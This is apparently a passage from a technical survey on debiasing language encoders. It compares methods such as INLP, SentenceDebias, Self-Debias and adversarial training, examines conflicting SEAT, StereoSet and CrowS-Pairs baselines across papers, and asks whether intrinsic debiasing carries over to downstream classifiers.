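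Grammatical gender creates problems that more text does not solve. In Spanish, "the doctor is tired" is "el médico está cansado" for a man and "la médica está cansada" for a woman, so swapping only the noun leaves the article and adjective in the wrong form. Projection has a different problem, because a single gender direction may mix grammar with social stereotypes.

Xiao and Li estimated their separate grammatical direction from nearly 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of Spanish and French, placing each noun in ten neutral templates. They tried three ways of finding the direction. The simplest was to subtract the average feminine vector from the average masculine one, and it gave the best balance. Across all their settings, it removed 93% of the gender difference between inanimate nouns and kept 82% of the difference between pairs such as "actor" and "actriz" (actress). A linear classifier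 removed 77% and kept 80%.

The separation was cleanest in BETO, an encoder trained only on Spanish, where the template method removed 98% and kept 92%. In mBERT, which is multilingual, it removed a similar share for Spanish but kept only 78%. This is a disadvantage for languages that have only a multilingual encoder.

Templates reduce the amount of text the method needs, but it still requires thousands of nouns labeled with their genders. Xiao and Li generated candidates with GPT-5.3-mini, kept those that appear in at least ten Wikipedia sentences, and checked the lists by hand. They tested only two closely related languages with two genders each, so the method may not transfer to German, which has three. They also did not remove social bias, so it is unknown whether separating out grammatical gender first improves debiasing.

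## How the methods compare against common baselines

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. Meade and colleagues instead compared five techniques developed by others. They applied them to three encoders (BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa) and to GPT-2, separately for gender, race and religion, and ran the same tests on every resulting model. The techniques were swapped text, extra dropout, SentenceDebias, INLP and Self-Debias, which adjusts a model's word predictions while the model is in use.

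### Five techniques on the same encoder

These are the results for gender in BERT.

| Technique | SEAT average | StereoSet stereotype score | CrowS-Pairs stereotype score | Language modelling score | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 60.28 | 57.25 | 84.17 | 77.74 |
| Swapped text | 0.722 | 59.61 | 56.11 | 83.08 | 77.52 |
| Dropout | 0.765 | 60.66 | 55.34 | 83.04 | 76.28 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 59.37 | 52.29 | 84.20 | 77.81 |
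| INLP | 0.204 | 57.25 | 51.15 | 80.63 | 76.76 |
| Self-Debias | – | 59.34 | 52.29 | 84.09 | – |

INLP had the best bias score on all three tests, but results for the other techniques varied by test. Swapped text made BERT look more biased on SEAT and slightly less biased on the other two. Dropout looked harmful on SEAT and StereoSet but beat swapped text on CrowS-Pairs. Meade and colleagues suggest that the two projection methods do well on SEAT because they are designed to remove all gender information from the vectors.

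Some of these differences are too small to rank the methods. Over three training runs, the StereoSet stereotype score averaged 59.45 with swapped text and 60.27 with dropout, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.55. Dropout therefore had no detectable effect on that test, and swapped text, SentenceDebias and Self-Debias scored about the same.

The GLUE averages are misleading too, because they give WNLI, a pronoun task with only 71 examples in the validation set used here, the same weight as every other task. With INLP, the WNLI score fell from 43.66 to 32.86. Over the other eight tasks, INLP averages 82.2 and unmodified BERT 82.0. Only dropout is clearly worse, at 81.2.

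For race and religion, the ranking changes completely.

| Technique | SEAT, race | StereoSet, race | CrowS-Pairs, race | SEAT, religion | StereoSet, religion | CrowS-Pairs, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 57.03 | 62.33 | 0.492 | 59.70 | 62.86 |
| Swapped text | 0.569 | 56.73 | 56.70 | 0.339 | 58.37 | 60.00 |
| Dropout | 0.554 | 57.07 | 59.03 | 0.377 | 59.13 | 55.24 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.612 | 57.78 | 62.72 | 0.439 | 58.73 | 63.81 |
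| INLP | 0.639 | 57.29 | 67.96 | 0.460 | 60.31 | 60.95 |
| Self-Debias | – | 54.30 | 56.70 | – | 57.26 | 56.19 |

INLP, the best technique for gender, made BERT's racial bias worse on all three tests. The word list may partly explain this. Meade and colleagues used six sets of group words for race, and three of them consist of place names, such as "Africa", "America" and "Asia". A classifier trained on sentences with these words could learn to recognise geography, and INLP would then remove directions that encode geography instead of race.

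### Why Self-Debias came out best

Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the strongest technique. Schick, Udupa and Schütze introduced it in 2021. When a sentence announcing discrimination makes a word more probable, their program multiplies the word's original probability by

exp(−λ × increase in probability),

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "nurse" has a probability of 0.20 after "she works as a" and 0.30 once the announcement precedes it. With λ = 10, the factor is e⁻¹ = 0.37, so the probability of "nurse" falls to 0.074. The program then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

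Across the three encoders, three kinds of bias and two benchmarks (StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs), Self-Debias moved the stereotype score closer to 50 in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions were for gender bias in ALBERT. Swapped text also succeeded in 16 of 18, but it lowered ALBERT's language modelling score by 11 to 14 points, whereas Self-Debias never lowered an encoder's score by more than 0.7. However, Self-Debias raised BERT's pseudo-perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly an encoder predicts hidden words, from 4.47 to 5.49.

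Self-Debias's first place also depends on which tests apply to it. It edits word predictions, which both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs score. It leaves the encoder's vectors unchanged, so it cannot affect SEAT results, and it is not an option for systems that use those vectors.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be merged

The survey predates most of the contrastive and prompt-based methods, so ranking them requires combining tables from several papers. However, the reported scores differ even for BERT without debiasing, whose average SEAT effect size for gender is about 0.35 in one line of papers and about 0.62 in another. The table below therefore groups the published scores of debiased versions by the baseline used.

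| Method | Papers in which BERT scores about 0.35 | Papers in which BERT scores about 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| SentenceDebias | 0.256 (Cheng and colleagues) | 0.434 (Meade and colleagues), 0.436 (Li and colleagues) |
| Swapped text | 0.25 (Guo and colleagues) | 0.722 (Meade and colleagues), 0.477 (Li and colleagues) |
| INLP | – | 0.204 (Meade and colleagues), 0.457 (Li and colleagues) |
| FairFil | 0.150 (Cheng and colleagues), 0.188 (He and colleagues) | 0.471 (Li and colleagues) |
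| Auto-Debias | 0.14 (Guo and colleagues), 0.20 (Shi and colleagues) | 0.671 (Li and colleagues), 0.772 (Galea and Borg) |

SentenceDebias gave consistent results, lowering the effect size by 28% from the lower baseline and by 30% from the higher one. Results for Auto-Debias were less consistent, with a 60% reduction in the paper that introduced it and increases in two others. FairFil still improved on BERT when Li and colleagues tested it, but by 24% instead of 58%.

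Copying a score into a table with a different baseline can even reverse the conclusion.

| Method and test | Score after debiasing | Untouched BERT in the original study | Untouched BERT in a later table |
|---|---|---|---|
| MABEL, SEAT for gender | 0.499 | 0.354, so bias rose | 0.621 (Li and colleagues), so bias fell |
| Context-Debias, SEAT for gender | 0.53 | 0.68, so bias fell | 0.35 (Guo and colleagues), so bias rose |
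| Dropout, CrowS-Pairs for race | 59.03 | 62.33, so bias fell | 58.12 (Lan and colleagues), so bias rose |

The Context-Debias score is also an average over three SEAT tests, while Guo and colleagues average six for BERT. The score matches the weaker, whole-sentence version of Context-Debias rather than the best version, which scored 0.46.

Tables that merge results from different papers are still appearing. In the 2026 paper by Lan and colleagues, most of the older methods' scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs match those of Meade and colleagues or Li and colleagues. INLP's StereoSet score for gender is given as 67.25 instead of 57.25, probably because of a typing error, so a three-point improvement looks like a seven-point deterioration. For race, the paper gives SEAT averages of 0.716 for BERT and 0.610 for SentenceDebias, but the BERT figure matches an average over five of Meade and colleagues'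 tests, while the SentenceDebias figure matches their average over seven. On the same five tests, SentenceDebias only lowered the average from 0.715 to 0.707.

Gandhi and colleagues' results may contain a similar mix-up. For a BERT that they trained with a simpler method related to RobustDebias, they report CrowS-Pairs scores of 57.25 for gender, 62.33 for race and 62.86 for religion. The survey reports exactly the same scores for unmodified BERT. This could be a coincidence, but it seems more likely that the baseline scores were copied.

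Averages over different sets of tasks cause the same problem. Li and colleagues list a GLUE average of 81.59 for MABEL and 79.24 for BERT, but MABEL's average leaves out WNLI. BERT averages 82.11 over the same eight tasks, so MABEL scored slightly lower.

### What causes the conflicting scores

Guo et al., Meade et al. and Li et al. all name the same BERT checkpoint (the particular published version of an encoder), so the choice of checkpoint does not explain BERT's two baselines. It does explain some other mismatches. For swapped text and dropout, Guo et al. tested the encoders that Webster et al. had released. According to *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025), which also used them, these are the larger BERT and the larger ALBERT. The BERT part of Guo et al.'s table therefore compares debiased versions of the larger BERT with an unmodified smaller one. Guo et al. also used the larger ALBERT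 for gender, while Meade et al. used the smaller.

Both groups of papers average the absolute values of their effect sizes, so this step is not the cause either. If Meade and colleagues had kept the signs, BERT's average would still have been 0.58.

The most likely reason the two baselines differ is the choice of sentence vector, but this is unconfirmed. SEAT's developers used the vector of BERT's marker token. Meade and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens when they fitted SentenceDebias and INLP, and may have done the same for SEAT. Delobelle and colleagues had already found that the choice of vector changes SEAT results considerably. Running SEAT on the same unmodified BERT model with both kinds of vector would settle the question.

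The same difference might explain why Auto-Debias failed to replicate, if its training corrects the marker's vector but leaves the other tokens' vectors biased, though this is also untested. A faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain the failure, because Li et al. ran the released code. He et al. rebuilt FairFil because they found no code for it in 2022, while Li et al. report using code from its developers a year later.

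Retraining is a known cause of the differences within the 0.62 group. Li and colleagues ran Meade and colleagues' implementation of INLP and got 0.457, more than double the survey's 0.204. Their score for untouched BERT matched the survey's to within 0.001, so the measurement was the same and the fitted projection must have differed. One possible source of the difference is the random sample of sentences from which INLP learns its directions.

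The two teams trained on very different sets of swapped text. Meade and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences, about a million in total, from a tenth of English Wikipedia. Li and colleagues used their own corpus of 10,510 sentences. Meade and colleagues' encoder averaged 77.52 on GLUE and scored 55.90 on the grammar task, while Li and colleagues' averaged 62.77 and scored 2.07. The higher scores show that swapping words does not in itself ruin an encoder.

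The small corpus is the most likely cause of the collapse. If Li and colleagues kept the survey's number of steps, they trained their encoder on each sentence dozens of times. Comparing CCPA with their swapped-text and dropout encoders is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with swapped text or dropout under suitable training.

### How much of the improvement is lost language ability

FairFil is the extreme case, with a stereotype score of 46.44 on StereoSet but a language modelling score of only 48.78. On CrowS-Pairs, it scored 62.89, further from the ideal than BERT's 57.86 in the same table.

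For less extreme cases, a rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose the damage makes an encoder guess on a share *q* of the StereoSet items and leaves its other answers unchanged. Both of its scores then move towards 50:

new score = (1 − q) × old score + q × 50.

INLP lowered BERT's language modelling score from 84.17 to 80.63. BERT lost 3.54 of its 34.17 points above 50, so *q* is about 10%. Its stereotype score was 10.28 points above 50, and guessing on 10% of items would lower that score by 1.1 points. The score fell by 3.0, so guessing could account for about a third of the improvement. The table applies the same calculation to other results for gender. The Auto-Debias row uses scores from Li and colleagues, and the other rows use the survey's scores.

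| Encoder and technique | Language modelling score | Stereotype score | Fall in stereotype score | Fall expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, INLP | 84.17 → 80.63 | 60.28 → 57.25 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| BERT, Auto-Debias | 84.17 → 81.76 | 60.28 → 57.33 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| RoBERTa, INLP | 88.93 → 88.23 | 66.32 → 60.82 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| ALBERT, swapped text | 89.77 → 77.11 | 59.93 → 55.85 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
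| ALBERT, dropout | 89.77 → 77.05 | 59.93 → 58.40 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

Damage to the model could explain most of the apparent debiasing of ALBERT, but not INLP's effect on RoBERTa. These estimates are approximate, partly because the survey's language modelling scores cover all StereoSet items while the stereotype scores used here cover only those about gender, and partly because a damaged model doesn't necessarily guess purely at random.

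Measures of language ability can also give conflicting results. Swapped text and dropout both lowered BERT's StereoSet language modelling score by about one point but improved its predictions of hidden words in Wikipedia. Meade and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra training on Wikipedia.

Debiasing often, but not always, reduces language ability. In the 2026 comparison by Gandhi and colleagues, Auto-Debias had a stereotype score of 53.16 and a language modelling score of 63.71. PCGU, which retrains only the weights most involved in preferring one group over another, had almost the same stereotype score (53.75) but a language modelling score of 84.71. The size of the loss also varies between studies, as Li and colleagues measured the language ability of Auto-Debias at 81.76.

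The same trade-off occurs in models that mainly generate text. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three ways of prompting such models to avoid bias. All three lowered stereotype scores on StereoSet, but they harmed language modelling so much that the ICAT scores, which combine both measures, fell.

### Race, religion and identities the tests leave out

Researchers have designed and tuned most methods for two genders in English, and the evidence for other groups is thinner and less consistent. Guo and colleagues left RoBERTa out of their experiment on race because its average SEAT effect size was only 0.05. Meade and colleagues' scores for RoBERTa on the same five tests average 0.32, and its CrowS-Pairs score for race was 63.57, higher than BERT's. Guo and colleagues thus relied on a questionable measurement to exclude an encoder that probably needed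 debiasing.

Debiasing can also overshoot. When Meade and colleagues applied SentenceDebias for religion to ALBERT, its CrowS-Pairs score fell from 60.00 to 25.71. The encoder scored the less stereotyped sentence higher in about three quarters of the 105 pairs, well above the half expected by chance. Yet its StereoSet score for religion fell from 60.32 to 56.09, which looks like a modest improvement.

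Newer comparisons have not settled which method best reduces racial bias. Gandhi and colleagues describe RobustDebias as best or second best for both gender and race on SEAT and CrowS-Pairs. Their table supports this for gender, and for race on SEAT, but RobustDebias's race score of 56.67 on CrowS-Pairs is the furthest from 50 of the five methods they compare. RobustDebias did have the advantage of handling gender, race and religion in one encoder, while Auto-Debias and two of the other methods needed a separate encoder for each kind of bias.

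Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, tested a wider set of alternatives, including swapped text, dropout, INLP, LEACE, SentenceDebias, Self-Debias and combinations of methods. Their own method starts from sentences such as "Alice explained the vision as best [blank] could". A program calculates how training would change the encoder's weights if the answer were "she" and if it were "he". A small network compresses this information into a single number *h*, which comes out near 1 for one gender and near −1 for the other, and learns to turn *h* back into a change of weights. The program then edits the encoder directly:

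new weights = old weights + α × change(h),

where α sets the size of the edit. Drechsel and Herbold report that the best result for gender came from combining this edit with INLP. This suggests that changing the weights and projecting the vectors remove partly different things, and that ranking single methods may miss the best option.

They cover three races and three religions by training on two groups at a time. Networks trained to distinguish Black from white often responded to the difference between white and non-white instead, and the networks for religion tended to treat Judaism and Islam as more similar to each other than to Christianity. Reducing the difference between one pair of groups can therefore have the unexpected effect of changing how the encoder treats a third.

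Combined identities have received even less attention. The survey's SEAT results for race include two tests of the "angry Black woman" stereotype. On one, BERT's effect size was 0.690. After debiasing for race, it was 0.619 with swapped text, 0.690 with dropout, 0.684 with SentenceDebias and 0.565 with INLP. All four results were still statistically significant. On the other test, BERT showed no significant association until dropout raised the effect size from −0.079 to 0.415. The techniques change associations with race as a whole, and nothing in their training refers to Black women. Guo and colleagues note that suitable word lists for combined identities do not yet exist.

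These comparisons provide no evidence about whether the methods reduce bias against non-binary people, because Meade, Li, Gandhi and Drechsel and their colleagues all treat gender as binary. Gandhi and colleagues call this a significant limitation that erases non-binary people. A method can get a perfect result on a binary test without making "they" any more probable. For example, if an encoder gives "he" a probability of 0.60, "she" 0.38 and "they" 0.02, debiasing might change the first two to 0.49 each and leave "they" at 0.02.

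The comparisons cover a narrow range of encoders. *From Prejudice to Parity* (2024) tested debiasing on newer embedding models such as BGE, but its sentence-similarity results for INLP and SentenceDebias cover only BERT and RoBERTa. The methods it did apply to the newer models often changed the correlation with human similarity ratings by about 0.15, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. Results from BERT may therefore be a poor guide to how debiasing affects the encoders now in use.

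### What a fair comparison would require

A comparison could avoid most of these problems without any new theory. It would need the following:

1. One team runs every method and the untouched encoder through the same code, and states the checkpoint, the sentence vector and the test items. No score comes from another paper.
2. Every method that needs text gets the same text, or the researchers report results at several corpus sizes. Each method's settings are tuned with equal effort on data separate from the final tests.
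3. Controls show what the debiasing itself adds. For swapped text, the control is an encoder with the same amount of further training on unswapped text. For Context-Debias, it is the run with random word lists.
4. Each bias score appears beside a measure of language ability and results on tasks with few training examples, where damage is easiest to see.
5. Results for race, religion and combined identities appear test by test, because averages hide reversals such as the one with dropout.
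6. The researchers repeat the debiasing several times and start from several versions of the encoder.

The last requirement is the most expensive, and few debiasing studies meet it. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared versions of BERT whose pre-training differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The researchers trained each version to resolve pronouns and measured how closely its gender preferences followed the share of women in each occupation. The correlation averaged 0.45 across versions, with a standard deviation of 0.11, about twice what randomness in the pronoun training alone would produce. Two versions differed by 0.20.

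On a similar test, Webster and colleagues' encoder trained on swapped text scored 0.25, and the public BERT scored 0.37. They trained their encoder from scratch, so the random seed alone could have caused the 0.12 difference. Methods that edit an existing encoder avoid this problem because the encoders before and after editing share a seed. But nearly all of these methods start from the same public BERT, and a method that works on that version may work less well on another.

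## Whether a debiased encoder makes the systems built on it fairer

The hope behind most of these methods is that a developer can debias an encoder once and make every system built on it fairer. Debiasing each system separately takes extra training, a fairness measure that suits the task and often a record of each person's gender or race. The methods rely on what Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, call the bias transfer hypothesis, which holds that stereotypes learned in pre-training carry over into a system's decisions after fine-tuning. If they do, removing them before fine-tuning should make the decisions fairer.

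### Whether intrinsic scores predict unfair decisions

Developers usually judge a debiased encoder by its intrinsic scores, so these scores need to predict how systems built on the encoder behave. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this on static word vectors in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained vectors with word2vec and fastText, making some versions less biased and others more biased by either removing sentences from the training text or moving chosen words closer together or further apart. They measured each version with the word-vector test that SEAT is based on, froze the vectors, and trained a system on them to resolve pronouns in English or detect hate speech in English or Spanish.

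Across hundreds of trained systems, no correlation between bias in the word vectors and bias in the systems' decisions held in all conditions. The correlation was clearest for pronoun resolution with word2vec, where more biased vectors led to moderately more biased decisions. With fastText, there was no significant correlation for the same task. In English hate speech detection, the correlation with one measure of unfairness was positive when the researchers had moved the vectors and negative when they had changed the training text. None of the overall results for Spanish showed a positive correlation.

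Intrinsic and extrinsic tests correlate poorly partly because they often cover different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with intrinsic tests built from the words in the extrinsic ones. The correlation with bias in pronoun resolution became moderate to high, but there was still little or none for hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with unfair decisions when both used the same dataset explained only 2.5% of the variation when computed on a different one. An intrinsic score can therefore be informative if it covers the words that matter for the decision, but the developer of a general-purpose encoder does not know which words those will be.

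Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, ran a similar test on seven BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT encoders. They debiased each in three ways, with Context-Debias, swapped text and extra dropout, which gave 28 encoders including the originals. The table shows how closely intrinsic and extrinsic measures agreed in ranking them, as measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. AULA is an intrinsic measure that scores CrowS-Pairs sentences without hiding any words. Each cell gives τ with the intrinsic measure applied before and after fine-tuning.

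| Decisions tested | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations (Bias-in-Bios) | −0.02, then 0.24 | −0.17, then −0.17 | −0.20, then 0.11 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.53, then 0.38 | −0.08, then 0.12 | 0.24, then 0.13 |
| Inference | 0.22, then 0.21 | 0.16, then 0.05 | 0.30, then 0.17 |

Only three of the 18 values (0.53, 0.38 and 0.30) were statistically significant. Even measuring the encoder after it had learned the task did not reliably improve the agreement. The 28 encoders fall into seven groups of closely related models, so they provide less independent evidence than 28 unrelated encoders would.

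Debiasing generally improved the intrinsic scores. The extrinsic scores improved for sentence similarity but tended to get worse for occupations and inference. For the smaller uncased BERT, Context-Debias improved all three intrinsic scores and worsened all three extrinsic ones.

*The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin, 2024) suggests that fine-tuning itself weakens the relationship between intrinsic and extrinsic bias scores. Across eight small instruction-following models, correlations between the two ranged from −0.02 to 0.25 after fine-tuning, and from 0.29 to 0.44 when the models received 16 examples in a prompt instead. But with only eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so none of these differs clearly from zero. Prompting also doesn't guarantee that debiasing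 carries over. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), which studied larger text-generating models, no prompt-based debiasing method consistently stopped bias from transferring.

### How fine-tuning restores an association

A classifier can learn a stereotype from accurate labels, even if the encoder starts out neutral. Suppose the classifier is trained on the biographies of 1,000 surgeons, 150 of them women, and 1,000 nurses, 900 of them women. Among both the men and the women in each job, three in ten biographies describe only general hospital work, which fits either job.

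| Vague biographies | Surgeons | Nurses | Answer with fewest errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 45 | 270 | Nurse |
| Men | 255 | 30 | Surgeon |

During fine-tuning, the classifier can lower its loss by using gender to decide these cases. If it does, and it classifies all the other biographies correctly, it recognises every male surgeon but only 70% of the female ones. This can happen as long as the encoder represents the person's gender, and methods such as swapped text are designed to keep that information.

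Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki call this label-related bias. Their example is a training pair in which "A woman is walking" is labelled as following from "A nurse is walking". Both sentences are harmless, but a model trained on that label learns that nurses are women. They also describe instance-related bias, in which the text itself states a stereotype and the encoder learns it through masked-word training. Ordinary fine-tuning does not include masked-word training, so labels are the more likely cause in most systems.

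To observe the relearning, they measured bias every 500 steps while fine-tuning two encoders and their debiased versions. Bias rose on all three tasks, with or without earlier debiasing. Some of this rise is unavoidable because a new classification layer starts with random parameters. A classifier that recognises hardly any surgeons cannot recognise many more male surgeons than female ones, so learning the task can itself open a gap. Comparing encoders at the same step is more informative than tracking the rise. Early in training, some debiased encoders were already more biased than the originals.

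The paper also links relearning to the balance of gendered words in the task data. Male words outnumbered female ones in all three datasets, with the smallest imbalance in sentence similarity and the largest in inference. The number of encoders that became more biased rose in the same order. However, three datasets would fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and these datasets also increase in size in that order, from 5,700 examples to 392,700. Longer training on larger datasets could explain the result equally well.

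### How much the task data explains

Steed and colleagues tried to separate the effects of pre-training and task data by changing each in turn. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they applied SentenceDebias at various strengths, added random noise to the word embeddings, or replaced all the pre-trained parameters with random ones.

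These changes had little effect on the occupation classifier's decisions. After SentenceDebias, it was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly if the surgeon was a man. Even at 50 times the normal strength, the gender gaps across occupations correlated at 0.96 with the original gaps. A classifier with no pre-training was less accurate (80.4% against 86.3%), but its gaps correlated at 0.93 with those of the pre-trained one. The biographies alone were therefore enough to produce almost the same pattern.

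A regression then estimated how the gaps depend on the encoder and the task data. In simplified form,

log(rate for women / rate for men) = β₀ + β₁ × encoder's bias + β₂ × share of women in the occupation + adjustments,

where the rates are true positive rates for one occupation. A 10% increase in the share of women was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of the two rates. Reducing the encoder's bias by 0.3 on a log scale, about as much as debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

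The encoder mattered more in toxicity classification, where the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments that mention certain groups. Its false positive rate for a group rose by 6.3% when the share of toxic comments among those mentioning the group increased by 10%, and by 3.7% when the encoder's negative associations with the group increased by one standard deviation. These figures depend on the increments chosen, so they don't show exactly how much of the unfairness comes from each source.

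Steed and colleagues equalised the number of men and women in each occupation in the task data, but this did not help. The resulting gaps still had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones, which is some evidence that the task data does not cause them. However, the researchers point out that the counts are only a proxy for bias, because balancing them does not change how the biographies describe men and women.

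Another possible reason is that pre-training and task data can each teach a model to associate identity groups with toxicity, so removing the association from only one of them may achieve little. In the toxicity experiment, removing from the task data every comment that mentioned an identity group barely changed the pattern of false alarms when RoBERTa was pre-trained (a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern). Without pre-training, the correlation fell to 0.09. The pre-trained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, and the researchers suspect that it had learned this from the word's use as an insult online.

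It would then be better to debias both. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) supports this for models that generate text. Reducing gender stereotypes in Gemma and Phi made their later decisions fairer in many settings, particularly when combined with debiasing for the task. However, intrinsic scores did not directly predict the improvement.

Steed and colleagues tested only SentenceDebias, which they applied to the word embeddings that enter the encoder, leaving the later layers unchanged. A method that retrains every layer might have a more lasting effect, so their results also don't rule out every kind of encoder debiasing.

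### Cases where debiasing carried over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found more lasting effects when they instead reduced bias while fine-tuning RoBERTa on a labelled task. They then discarded the classification layer and fine-tuned the encoder on another dataset with no further debiasing.

For hate speech, they used a method called explanation regularisation, which limits how much a classifier relies on words such as "Muslim". A program removes the word from a text and measures how much the prediction changes. The training goal is

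L = L(task) + α × Σ (change in prediction)², summed over the listed words in the text.

If removing "Muslim" from "I am a Muslim" lowers the hate score from 0.8 to 0.2, the penalty is α × 0.6² = 0.36α. The results below for bias against African American English and for gender bias use adversarial training, which penalises the encoder when the demographic group can be predicted from its output.

The table separates the effect of debiasing from the effect of an extra round of training. The first two rows sum how far each identity term's false positive rate is from the overall rate. The third row is the share of African American English tweets that the classifier correctly treats as harmless, and the fourth is the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences on WinoBias.

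| Later task | Better | Ordinary fine-tuning | Earlier task, no debiasing | Earlier task, debiased | Debiased on the later task itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab | Lower | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Hate speech on Stormfront | Lower | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Toxicity, African American English | Higher | 78.8% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 77.5% |
| Pronoun resolution | Lower | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | – |

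Most of the improvement on hate speech came from the extra training. On Gab, a social network, the score fell by 7.8 points, and extra training without debiasing accounted for 6.0 of them. The evidence that debiasing itself helps is stronger for dialect, where training on the earlier task helped only when it included debiasing. It is also stronger when both rounds of training used halves of the same Gab dataset. In that test, the score fell from 21.5 to 17.7 without debiasing and to 10.0 with it.

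Gender was the exception, because debiasing on biographies before training for pronoun resolution left the system more biased than ordinary fine-tuning did. The training on biographies had itself added bias. Reducing all three kinds of bias in one encoder was also unreliable. With one combination of methods, five of six runs produced a pronoun system that barely worked.

Jin and colleagues investigated why the effect of debiasing can survive fine-tuning. They measured how strongly each training step pushed the encoder to change its reliance on identity terms. After debiasing, this push remained small throughout later fine-tuning, so there was little pressure on the encoder to relearn the association. Freezing the encoder to preserve the effect often made the results worse. In the dialect experiment, it reduced the share of tweets correctly treated as harmless from 81.2% to 64.8%, perhaps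 because a frozen encoder leaves the classifier with only crude cues.

In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko and colleagues dismiss Jin and colleagues' findings as limited to one model and two datasets about gender. Jin and colleagues did use one model, but they tested six datasets, four of them about hate speech or toxicity. Gender was their least successful case, so the two papers disagree less than this criticism suggests. Jin and colleagues' approach also needs a labelled earlier task with the same kind of bias as the later one, so it does not fulfil the original hope of debiasing an encoder once for all purposes.

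The general-purpose debiasing methods MABEL and CCPA also reduced bias after ordinary fine-tuning, but the improvement depended on the task. MABEL helped much more on WinoBias than on Bias-in-Bios, possibly because the labels in Bias-in-Bios are correlated with gender, which gives the classifier more opportunity to relearn the association.

### Adversarial training during the task

Instead of hoping that earlier debiasing will last, a developer can reduce bias while the system learns its task. Co2PT does this with counterfactual pairs. Adversarial training instead adds a second classifier, the adversary, which tries to identify the person's group. Each training step works as follows:

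1. A shared network turns the input into a vector. The network can be the encoder itself or a few layers on top of a frozen encoder.
2. One output layer uses the vector to predict the answer to the task, such as a candidate's score. The adversary uses the same vector to predict gender.
3. The program calculates the error of each prediction and adjusts both output parts to reduce their own errors, so the adversary gets better at recognising gender.
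4. Before the adversary's error signal reaches the shared network, a gradient reversal layer multiplies it by −1. The shared network therefore changes in the direction that makes gender harder to predict.

For a parameter θ in the shared network, the update is

θ ← θ − η × [∂L(task)/∂θ − λ × ∂L(gender)/∂θ],

where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the debiasing. Suppose the two derivatives are 0.4 and 0.6. With λ = 0.5, the bracket is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the parameter still moves in the direction that improves the task, but only a quarter as far as it would without the adversary. With λ = 1, the bracket is −0.2, and the parameter moves in the opposite direction, sacrificing some accuracy to hide gender.

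As with INLP, a stronger classifier might still find gender after the adversary fails. The shared network can also raise the adversary's error by making it predict the wrong gender with high confidence, in which case reversing the predictions would reveal gender. Continued training should correct this as the adversary adapts, but the network and the adversary may keep adjusting to each other without converging. Jin and colleagues found that adversarial training produced unusable classifiers when they tried to hide mentions of identity groups in hate speech, where those mentions are often relevant to the task.

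### Separating fair and biased features with BATED

Standard adversarial training needs to know each person's group. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *BATED*, try to avoid this requirement with a model that is biased on purpose. Several of them had also worked on CCPA and CD3. BATED has three parts:

1. A contrastive objective trains a biased "teacher", which is independent of any particular task.
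2. A variational autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input, splits the encoder's vector into a "fair" part and a "biased" part.
3. The teacher guides what goes into the biased part, while the system learns the task from the fair part.

Because the original vector must be reconstructed from the two parts, they should tend to preserve its information between them. If the biased part already contains the information about gender, the reconstruction depends less on the fair part repeating it. In tests on seven pre-trained models and three tasks, BATED outperformed earlier methods overall in fairness and task performance.

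Qian, Hu and colleagues (2025) have a similar aim in *Disentangling Biased Representations*. They isolate each demographic attribute with prompts specific to it, and limit how much information the task features share with that attribute. They tested this method on six language models and two classification tasks.

BATED's main practical advantage is that it does not need sensitive personal data for training. The developer still needs some group labels to check whether the finished system is fair. The method also depends on the teacher, which may not detect a bias specific to one employer or dataset.

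### A test on recruitment

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys compared adversarial training with the simpler option of removing names, pronouns and titles from biographies. They embedded the biographies with nine frozen embedding models, including static word vectors, BERT, dedicated sentence encoders and two commercial models from OpenAI. They then trained a small network to score synthetic CVs from the embedded biographies and structured information such as education and experience.

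The dataset gives each candidate two scores, one unbiased and one biased by gender. The researchers trained the system on the biased scores because real employers usually have only past decisions to learn from. They then used the unbiased scores to identify the 100 best candidates in the test set and counted how many of them the system placed in its own top 100.

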